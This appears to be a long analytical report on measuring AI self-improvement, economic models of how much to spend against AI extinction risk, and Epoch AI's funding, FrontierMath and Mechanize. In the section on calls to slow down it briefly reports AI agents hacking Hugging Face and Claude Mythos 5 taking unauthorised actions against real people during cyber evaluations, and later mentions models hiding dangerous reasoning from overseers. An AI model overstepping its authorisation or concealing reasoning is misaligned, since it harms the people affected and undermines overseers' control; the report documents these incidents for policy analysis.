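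A twofold threshold could also give a late warning. In the earlier example with λ at 1.2, the pace of progress doubles only after five doublings of efficiency, almost four years after the acceleration begins. All the remaining doublings, however many there are, happen within the next four years, so a company that waited for the threshold would have used up half the available time. METR recommends tracking earlier signs, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on each input to research. These are also the data that Cunningham and colleagues most want companies to release.

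### Calls to slow down

Anthropic's June report is the best evidence that measurement prompted a call for restraint. It combined internal figures, such as the share of merged code that Claude had written, with an argument that the world needs the option to slow or pause AI development. Nolan described this as urging an industry-wide pause. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considered three futures: progress levels off, people still control the direction while AI does far more of the work, or AI improves itself without them. Anthropic thought the first was unlikely because it saw no sign of a slowdown.

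Anthropic based its report on its own data and on trends such as METR's time horizons. The report came out before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and before METR announced the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues in late July, so neither can have prompted it.

The causes of the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" are harder to separate, because it appeared in the same month as the attack. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) quotes its request that the US government support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By mid-September, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed, according to a post on a Korean forum for AI programmers, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). The letter warned that AI development might accelerate rapidly, which is the concern of research on self-improvement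 and not a lesson of one cyberattack, but its signatories may have felt more urgency after the attack.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress. According to the Korean post, his reasons were that AI across the industry had begun to improve itself and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The self-improvement loop can exist, as Amodei says, and not yet be strong enough to sustain an acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues concluded. The two claims seem to conflict because people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI helping at all with its own development to AI doing it without people. A politician who heard only one of them could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

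Incidents seem to have influenced companies' decisions more than measures and models have. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked Hugging Face. AI/TLDR's *Daily Digest* (2026) says that Anthropic's August Risk Report raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", and cited incidents in cyber evaluations, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people. Companies could connect these incidents to particular models and faulty controls, so they had an obvious next step, whereas an estimate that each ECI point adds 9% to research effort doesn't suggest one.

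There is no binding agreement to slow AI development. President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own, while Mark Zuckerberg said that companies should rely on independent evaluators. Anthropic has promised to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, and have them monitor measures such as the automation index. Those evaluators could check Claude's ratings against human grades for a sample of tasks. Anyone negotiating a slower pace would need a similar check on what each company reported.

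## Economic models of how much to spend against extinction risk

Slowing AI down for safety would mean giving up some economic growth. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist whose 1995 model of innovation underlies the estimates of self-improvement, has tried to work out when that trade is worth making, and how much people should spend to make AI safer if developers don't slow down. His answers depend heavily on a few assumptions, and his best-known spending figures seem to rest partly on a mistake about costs.

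### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises the growth of consumption to 10% a year, but that each year of using it carries some chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using AI as long as

yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If the extinction risk is 1% a year, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so society should go on. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and society should stop at once. Jones admits that he made up both risk figures, and nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

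As people get richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to extra consumption. In the 1% case, society should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon it reaches that point depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and society should use AI for 40 years. That would make people 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

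The answers differ so much because well-being has an upper limit when γ is 2. On Jones's scale, death scores 0, an average American life today scores 6, and a life with infinite consumption scores only 7. Someone would therefore accept at most a one in seven chance of death to move from 6 to 7. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would gradually raise well-being toward 7 anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

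That 7% comes from a second version of the model, in which society takes the whole risk at once by deciding to use AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | The same, with mortality halved | Infinite consumption at once | The same, with mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
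| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Halving mortality, from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, so they can justify a much larger risk. When γ is 2 or 3, medical progress matters far more to the decision than wealth does. Two people who agree about the danger of AI could therefore disagree about whether to build it, if one expects it to cure most diseases and the other expects it only to make people richer.

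Giving more weight to future generations can either raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing for mortality, because extinction would destroy more. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would also live longer. The second result is a good reason to distrust the model. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and people can never achieve the same medical progress without accepting the extinction risk.

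The model also allows only two choices, to use AI now or never. Jones notes that it may be better to wait until AI is safer. Suppose that γ is 2, that AI would bring infinite consumption and halve mortality, and that using it today carries a 20% risk of extinction. Using it now is better than never using it, since 20% is below the 30.4% cutoff. But under these assumptions, a ten-year delay would be better still if it reduced the risk to below about 17%. An online extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, examines pauses. Its code originally returned the wrong optimum. After a correction in August 2025, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

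### What a lower risk is worth

In his later paper, Jones assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks how much to spend on reducing the danger. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person. That is more than the country's yearly output per person, about $85,000. Jones compares this with Covid, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

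Willingness to pay sets an upper limit on spending, because the money might not remove the risk. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

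The recommended share of GDP falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk can be eliminated. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The recommended share averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

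Jones concludes that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP to reduce extinction risk. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts this at more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", but gave no figure for current spending.

The March 2025 draft appears to overstate these shares. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. It would reduce the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 at Jones's value of $10 million a life. The recommended policy would therefore cost about four times what the risk reduction is worth. The draft counts ten years of spending when calculating the risk reduction, but it appears to count only one year of lost consumption as the cost.

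The table compares the draft's formula with the same formula when all ten years of lost consumption count. The draft reports only the first two figures in the middle column. The 5% risk is the lower of two medians that Jones quotes from a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, but the survey question was not limited to the next ten years.

| Assumptions | Yearly share of GDP, draft formula | Yearly share of GDP, all ten years' costs |
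|---|---|---|
| 1% risk | 15.8% | 0 |
| 1% risk, with some weight on one future generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% risk | 33% | 8.3% |
| 5% risk, and a 50% chance that spending does nothing | 26% | 0.6% |

Jones's main case doesn't justify any spending once all the costs are counted, but assuming a higher risk or some concern for future generations does. The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), still concludes that at least 1% is justified in most cases. That may still be right, but it requires more pessimism about AI, more concern for future people or more confidence that safety spending works than the draft suggests.

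The last row shows how much the best share depends on whether spending works. With a 5% risk, a 50% chance that the money achieves nothing cuts the best share from 8.3% to 0.6%. If the chance that it works falls below about 47%, the best share is zero. Jones has no data on effectiveness, and in his simulations a year's GDP could eliminate anywhere from zero to 99% of the removable risk. Better evidence on effectiveness would be more useful to a government deciding how much to spend than a more exact estimate of the value of life.

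A government can also ask the simpler question of how much a programme must reduce the risk of extinction to justify its cost. This avoids Jones's assumptions about effectiveness. With about 340 million Americans and each life valued at $10 million, spending $310 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one in 11,000. For a programme costing $1 billion, the threshold is about one in 3.4 million. The first billion would presumably buy the most obvious safeguards, so it could easily be worthwhile even if spending 8% of GDP would be a waste. Few people could say confidently whether a particular programme meets its threshold, but officials can at least debate the question for one programme at a time.

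In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner calculate what a benevolent planner would pay to make sure that transformative AI turned out well. Even with risk estimates as low as those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year forever. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But their calculation assumes that the payment removes the risk completely, so it gives the most that safety could be worth and doesn't show how much a government should spend on safeguards that may fail.

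*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects to an assumption behind these models, that a superintelligent AI with different aims would harm people. It argues that economists should first ask what incentives such an AI would have to help or harm people. If those incentives favoured cooperation, the risk that Jones multiplies by the value of life would be smaller. A planner would need strong evidence of such incentives before relying on them, since the same reasoning could also lead to a higher estimate of the risk.

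### What interest rates could reveal

Jones has to assume a level of risk. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a way to find out what investors believe about AI, using the real interest rate, which is the interest rate after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect to be dead have no reason to save at all. Either expectation should push real rates up. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard equation:

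r = ρ + g ÷ σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is consumption growth, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. ρ is their preference for having things sooner, which includes the chance that they will not be alive later. If ρ is 1%, σ is 1 and consumption grows by 1% a year, the real rate is 2%. If AI raises growth to 30%, the rate becomes 31%. A 3% yearly chance of extinction would add about three percentage points even without extra growth.

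Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth by comparing ten-year real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years, for up to 89 countries. Where they could, they used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so that they didn't have to estimate how much inflation investors expected. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of about half a point.

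The effect has the right sign, but changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. Chow and colleagues also excluded cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys. A jump from 2% to 30% would be more than fifty times that limit, so the test is weak evidence of how markets would react.

The evidence on death is less direct. A new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives and led them to save more and spend more on education, which supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner. But someone who expects to die young may still save for their children, whereas extinction would leave nobody to inherit.

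Several objections concern the equation itself. If AI makes the future more uncertain as well as richer on average, people may save more as a precaution, which pushes interest rates down. New goods could also keep extra money valuable to people who are already rich. Inequality may matter most, since the owners of AI could become very rich while everyone else saves more because they fear losing their wages.

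Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built models in which AI could either raise or lower interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, found that rates would rise substantially before transformative AI arrived if richer households would control more of the AI labour. In a later model, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero.

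Markets have reacted in the opposite direction to what the simple equation predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bonds before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

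In the simplest model, this means each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) by 0.098 points. If the effects on growth lasted and added up, 30 releases would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 points a year, most of the normal American rate. Investors can hardly have believed that, so something else was probably lowering yields.

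Andrews and Farboodi list several other explanations and say their data cannot distinguish between them. For example, wealthy owners of AI may save more of their gains and buy safe bonds. Good news about AI may also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question whether investors have become more pessimistic about growth.

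Interest rates have not risen as the original argument says they would if investors expected transformative AI soon. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, recorded on March 31, 2026, Halperin discussed why interest rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's expectations of growth.

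A funder can infer little from low interest rates about whether investors expect transformative AI soon. Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate that investors do expect it, and thinks rates would stay low 90% of the time if they don't. If the simple equation is right, rates might stay low only 10% of the time when investors do expect it, so low rates should cut the estimate to 10%. If Maresca's later model and the other objections raise the chance of low rates in that case to 60%, the estimate falls only to 40%.

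Even that would be an estimate of what investors believe, and they could be wrong. A rise in interest rates would be just as hard to use, because rates rise whether investors expect enormous wealth or extinction. A government would need other evidence to tell which one they expected.

### Whether economists can help

Some people who work on AI risk think the economics of transformative AI deserves much less attention than it gets. They argue that ordinary economics is good enough if AI changes little, and that economists will have nothing left to study if AI kills everyone or produces so much that nothing is scarce. The field would then be useful only in scenarios between these extremes, which one sceptic guessed make up about a fifth of the possibilities.

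This argument is about the world after transformative AI, but the decisions that determine whether there is a catastrophe come earlier. Before transformative AI, companies still compete for customers and investors, and governments can still tax and fine them. In conversation with Gilson, Jones described the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company thinks the others will carry on even if it slows down, and that it may be safer than they are, so it keeps going. All of them could be better off if they slowed down together.

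Sceptics also complain that economists have been slow to take AI seriously. Chow and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date for human-level AI was before 2050, while economists' was after 2070. In a 2023 survey of European economists, 36% expected AI to leave global growth unchanged over the next ten years, and many of the rest expected only a small increase. The complaint is partly fair, but superforecasters and AI specialists also underestimated how fast AI would improve. The complaint is also a better reason to ignore economists' timelines than to ignore their work on incentives.

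*How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a 2026 guide for economists who want to work on the problem, accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging that economic forecasts have a mixed record and recommending humility. Most of its suggestions concern incentives rather than forecasts. For example, economists have studied how an employer should pay a worker whose options the employer doesn't fully know. Paying a fixed share of output is best under certain conditions, one of which is that the worker can't severely harm the employer. An advanced AI could break that condition, so the guide suggests studying which arrangement would best balance an AI's usefulness against the chance of catastrophe.

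Liability is another example. The guide asks what penalties AI companies should face if their models hide dangerous reasoning from the people overseeing them, and who should bear the cost when a company publishes a model's weights and can no longer control how people use it. At $10 million a life, a company worth $1 trillion could pay for at most 100,000 deaths. The threat of damages beyond that would not make it more careful, because it would already be bankrupt. Lawsuits alone therefore can't deter the worst accidents, and governments would need to set rules that apply before an accident or make companies buy insurance.

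Defenders of the field add that governments listen to economists more than to most academics. A Stanford paper that applies cost-benefit analysis to extinction may persuade finance ministries that would ignore a warning from campaigners. This is plausible, but it also means that errors can spread. An official who repeated the 8% average without checking the costs could discredit a good case for spending much less.

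The guide warns that journals may be reluctant to publish work on extreme outcomes such as extinction, but Jones published *The AI Dilemma* (2024) in one of the American Economic Association's journals. Other researchers have taken up his models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites both of his papers on AI risk, along with new work on how competitors might cooperate to avoid a catastrophe and how fast AI should develop. Open Philanthropy put a copy of *AGI and the EMH* on its website, so the interest-rate argument reached at least one large funder.

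Researchers and a funder noticed the work, but none of these examples is a change in a budget. Jones has suggested a policy that would change budgets by taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research. A government could adopt it without settling whether the right share of GDP is 1% or 8%, but it would still have to decide which research to fund.

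## Epoch AI, FrontierMath and the charge that measurement speeds up AI development

Funding research on AI progress may speed up that progress as well as produce better information. Critics have often made this charge against Epoch AI, whose data many other studies of AI progress use. Epoch is a useful test case because it discloses its funding sources in unusual detail and its director has been open about his views on risk.

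### Who pays Epoch

Epoch AI began in April 2022 with a founding team of seven, including Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu and Lennart Heim. *Announcing Epoch* gave the organization's purpose as supporting AI strategy and improving forecasts of transformative AI. Epoch's *2022 impact report* added that it wanted to enable better governance of the economic transition AI would bring.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, provided the first $1.96 million. The grants listed in Epoch AI's *Our funding* bring the foundation's total to about $48 million, nearly half of it from a single $22.7 million grant in October 2026. Epoch also does paid work, some of it for the companies whose models it measures.

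| Client | Work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Creating the FrontierMath benchmark; later an audit of its data and a verifier for a set of open problems | 2024–26 |
| Google DeepMind | Model evaluations, a joint report and a test of an AI mathematician | 2024–26 |
| xAI | Model evaluations | 2025 |
| Bridgewater Associates, an investment firm | Consultations | 2025–26 |
| Sequoia Capital Global Equities | Research on trends in scaling reinforcement learning | 2025 |
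| UK science department | Consultations | 2024–25 |
| EU AI Office | Technical consultations | 2026 |

Epoch AI says it is neutral on whether advancing AI is good for the world. It accepts that many of its projects may help advance it, but says it chooses them because they improve public understanding. It also holds shares in AI and chip companies so that it will have more money if AI becomes very important. That is a sensible hedge, but it gives Epoch a financial interest in the success of an industry it is supposed to measure impartially.

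### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, paid for a pilot, and OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems. Epoch hired more than 60 mathematicians to write problems and told them to keep their work secret. It announced the benchmark in November 2024. On December 20, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that had scored about 25%, while earlier models had scored only 2%. Epoch publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time that day, in a new version of its paper.

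In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many contributors had not known who was paying. Besiroglu replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the time of the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He said OpenAI could see a large fraction of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train models on them.

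Epoch AI published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owns all 300 problems and has the solutions to all but 50. Epoch can test any company's models on them, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. The contract explains why contributors did not hear OpenAI's name. It does not explain why many of them did not hear about a sponsor at all, because it had never stopped Epoch from telling them that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

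The 50 problems were also less of a safeguard at the time than Besiroglu's reply suggested. He wrote as if Epoch already had a set that OpenAI had not seen, but the forum user bruce pointed out in *bruce's Shortform* that Epoch's lead mathematician had said the set was still being developed. The mathematician thought o3's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it without running its own test. An OpenAI employee said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1.

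Open Philanthropy continued to support FrontierMath, giving Epoch $70,000 in March 2025 to improve the benchmark, partly by measuring how well human mathematicians did on it. The grant's description, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*, places the grant in the foundation's work on potential risks from advanced AI.

### Mechanize

On April 17, 2025, Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett launched Mechanize, a company to automate the whole economy. According to Fortune, Barnett had already left Epoch, and the other two planned to stay for about another month. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) put the potential market at $60 trillion a year, the world's total wages. They wanted to achieve the abundance that automation would create "as soon as possible".

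Mechanize sells reinforcement learning environments to leading AI companies. An environment simulates a piece of work, such as fixing a bug in a program, and grades the model's attempt. A benchmark also consists of tasks and a way of grading them, so people who have learned to write good benchmarks already have much of the skill needed to build environments. Researchers who run a benchmark report the grades, while a company that uses an environment trains the model with them, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high grade.

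Friedman also invested in Mechanize, as did Marcus Abramovitch, the forecaster who wants funders to stop paying for forecasting. In early 2026 the company said it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million (Infobae, *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize*, 2026). By August, Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff and license its technology (Dina, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, 2026). Google completed the deal in September, by which time Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind (IT之家, *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板*, 2026). The $1.5 billion figure comes from reports of the talks, so the final price may be different.

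### Benchmarks as training targets

The main objection to giving OpenAI the FrontierMath problems was that it could use them to guide its research while keeping its promise not to train on them. As commenters on the LessWrong post explained, a company can test many small models and half-trained versions on a benchmark, see which changes raise the score and apply those changes to its next large model. If Epoch had kept the problems to itself and tested only finished models, OpenAI would have learned its final score but could not have used the benchmark in this way.

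At first, FrontierMath was probably too hard to be very useful for such experiments. A model that scored 2% would solve about five of the 250 problems for which OpenAI had solutions, and a small experimental model might solve none, even if a change had improved it. The benchmark would become more useful as models got better. OpenAI also had little time to use it on o3, because Epoch began collecting the problems only a few months before OpenAI announced the model. These facts make OpenAI's statement about o3 more plausible, but they aren't evidence about later models.

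One commenter estimated from job advertisements that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. At the median rate of spending in August 2026, $2 million would pay for a year of coding agents for about 13 OpenAI researchers. OpenAI could easily have afforded to commission similar problems itself, so Epoch's involvement probably only saved it some time, except on problems by mathematicians who would have refused to work for OpenAI. Some contributors may have thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous AI, and Epoch took away their chance to refuse by not telling them about OpenAI's involvement.

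The benefits of a benchmark are also uncertain. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US argues that no scientific result will persuade lawmakers unless people also campaign for specific policies. Jim Babcock, another participant in that discussion, replied that experts also need test results to understand how far AI has come. Both could be right, in which case the value of FrontierMath depends on whether those experts make decisions that its scores can change.

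### Charts and investment

Epoch has done work for Bridgewater and Sequoia, which is direct evidence that investors want this kind of research. It has also published its data for anyone to use. It is much harder to show that an investor put more money into AI because of this research. Investors have less need of trend data when they can see a company's sales growing rapidly. The Information reports, for example, that Fleet, a rival of Mechanize with Sequoia among its backers, increased its annualised revenue from $1 million to more than $60 million in less than a year.

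The compute trend gives a rough way to convert extra investment into time. If charts permanently raise spending on training compute by a fraction x, developers reach each level of compute earlier by

years gained = ln(1 + x) ÷ ln(yearly growth in training compute)

The table uses the recent growth rate of fourfold a year and, for comparison, a slower rate that might apply once companies can't increase their budgets as quickly.

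| Extra spending | Time gained if compute grows 4 times a year | Time gained if it grows 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 hours | 22 hours |
| 1% | 2.6 days | 9 days |
| 10% | 25 days | 86 days |

If an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point, losing 2.6 days would raise it by about one in 14,000. A chart that increased investment by 1% would have to reduce the risk by at least that much in other ways to be worth publishing. Nobody can measure an effect that small in either direction, so supporters and critics both have to rely on judgement. The calculation does suggest that a chart would have to attract a very large amount of investment to shorten the time for preparation by even a month.

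### Forecasts and racing

A forecast that powerful AI is near can make a government more cautious, but it can also make it more determined to build it before its rivals do. Sevilla, Epoch's director, says that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that also predicts powerful AI soon, relied heavily on Epoch's work. He disagrees with the perspective of both. He opposes export controls and thinks AI will go better if countries adopt it gradually as a general-purpose technology, instead of treating it like a weapon.

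It is hard to find a decision to race that clearly resulted from a forecast, especially since AI companies were already competing for customers. A forecast could still affect the pace of AI development more than any benchmark. If it led a government to start a national programme that raised spending on compute by 10%, it would speed up development by about as much as ten charts that each raised spending by 1%. The same forecast could slow development by more than that if it led two governments to agree on a slower pace.

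### People who go on to build AI

Mechanize is the strongest evidence for any of these side effects, because the people, the product and the customers are all known. One reader quoted by Fortune took the launch as near confirmation that Epoch's research was feeding directly into work on frontier capabilities. The founders took their skills and reputations with them, though it is not clear that they used any of Epoch's benchmarks. Google reportedly offered about 30 times the total that Coefficient Giving has granted to Epoch, so it evidently expected the team to improve its models.

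The price does not measure how much sooner AI will arrive. Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in coding, and AI companies could buy environments from Fleet and other suppliers. The founders might have gone to an AI company even if Epoch had never existed. Sevilla says he had chances to join major AI developers but stayed at Epoch because he thought the work there would do more good.

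Research groups also train people who work on reducing risk. Heim, who was on the same founding team as Besiroglu, later helped write the European Commission's study of compute thresholds. A funder should consider all the careers a group has made possible, rather than judge it by its most famous departure. Three people who start a successful company could still have a larger effect than a greater number who advise governments.

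### Whether the motive matters

Critics had questioned Epoch's aims before Mechanize existed. A LessWrong user asked how Epoch was making the world better if it told investors which bottlenecks to work on and hardly mentioned the dangers. Sevilla answered that he had helped start Epoch to get evidence about AI and its risks, and that this was still a large part of his motivation. But he said he had become more sceptical of the risk over the previous two years, partly because AI had developed more gradually than he expected. He was now more worried about the concentration of power than about a violent takeover by AI.

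He also said that Epoch's management had chosen not to discuss or measure risk publicly because its staff disagreed about the danger, doing so would have put off some of the people it wanted to reach, and he thought the evidence was too weak to meet Epoch's standards. After the Mechanize launch, he repeated that people at Epoch held different views and argued that others did not need to share his beliefs to find its work useful.

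Michael Dickens, who writes about existential risk, found this unsatisfactory. He and others he knew of had assumed that Epoch was trying to reduce existential risk. Sevilla had said he supported somewhat faster AI development, partly so that his family and friends could benefit. Dickens thought this position almost impossible to justify unless people not yet born count for very little. He also felt bad about singling out Epoch, because it had been unusually honest. He guessed that for each organisation like it, at least three others only pretended to care about the risk.

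Dickens made a related complaint about METR's time horizons. He recalled people calling the results exciting, and could not understand that reaction from anyone who thought AI might kill everyone. He later looked for the posts he remembered but could not find them. Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that METR had given a much more precise measurement of something that was already happening. He thought reducing people's confusion about such an important question was very valuable, and did not really consider it capabilities research. Nanda works for an AI developer, as he pointed out, but his distinction is useful. A developer can use METR's chart to compare its models with others, while an environment from Mechanize directly improves those models.

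Research can reduce risk even if the researchers have other motives. According to Sevilla, two senior people at Open Philanthropy particularly praised Epoch's paper on algorithmic progress because it fed directly into their models. If those models led to a better grant, the benefit would be the same whether Epoch wrote the paper to prevent a catastrophe or out of curiosity.

Motives matter more for decisions that readers do not see, such as which projects to start and which results to keep private. Sevilla accepts that FrontierMath and a paper on distributed training plausibly sped up AI development, and says Epoch was willing to accept that in exchange for better public evidence. Someone who thinks faster progress is mildly good will accept that effect more often than someone who thinks it is dangerous. Sevilla also said he would not wait a hundred years for AI even if that cut the chance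 of a bad outcome from 15% to 1%. A funder who would accept that delay can still use Epoch's data, but Epoch may not make the same decisions about what to publish as the funder would.

### Disclosure, contracts and private tests

Epoch has promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. Our World in Data, which publishes charts on global problems, now notes beside its FrontierMath scores that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested. Disclosure lets mathematicians decline to contribute and lets readers discount the results, but it does not make the benchmark less useful to OpenAI.

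Funding contracts can further limit developers' access to a benchmark and their use of it. A philanthropist could pay for a benchmark on condition that no developer receives the problems. For FrontierMath, this would have cost at most $2 million. If a developer pays, the researchers can insist on naming it from the start and getting a written promise about how it will use the data. Commenters pressed Epoch to get OpenAI's verbal agreement in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that this would help because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept its word. Another commenter replied that breaking a written promise would at least carry a greater legal risk if a whistleblower revealed it.

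A research group's views can also change before it has spent its grants. In February 2023 Epoch was raising funds to last until September 2025. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether an organisation whose views have changed should offer to return unspent money if its donors would no longer have given it. Shorter grants would reduce this problem but would leave researchers more dependent on their funder's approval. Coefficient Giving has known about Sevilla's views and Mechanize for well over a year, so it made its latest grant knowing about both.

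Private test sets protect the accuracy of a benchmark better than they prevent acceleration. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 FrontierMath problems whose solutions OpenAI has. If it did not cheat and the 50 private problems are equally hard, it should solve 12 or 13 of them, but chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points between the two scores. The private set would reveal only fairly blatant cheating. It would not reveal whether OpenAI had used the 250 problems to find better training methods, because those methods would raise both scores. To prevent that, Epoch would have had to keep every problem private and limit how often OpenAI could test its models.

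Researchers can also delay publication or give results only to selected readers. People were debating the possible harms of open publication as soon as Epoch launched. A commenter on the forum version of *Announcing Epoch* argued for somewhat more openness but accepted that researchers had to consider how others might misuse their work. According to Epoch AI's *What is Epoch*, the organization already writes some private reports, including one on biological sequence models for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio.

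Delaying publication is most useful for findings that developers do not already have, such as a better way to train a model across several data centres. It is much less useful for capability measurements, because a developer usually knows what its own model can do before outsiders do. Holding back a chart for six months would mainly keep it from governments and the public. Researchers could brief officials first and publish later, but officials who wanted to act on the results would then have to defend their decision without showing anyone the evidence.
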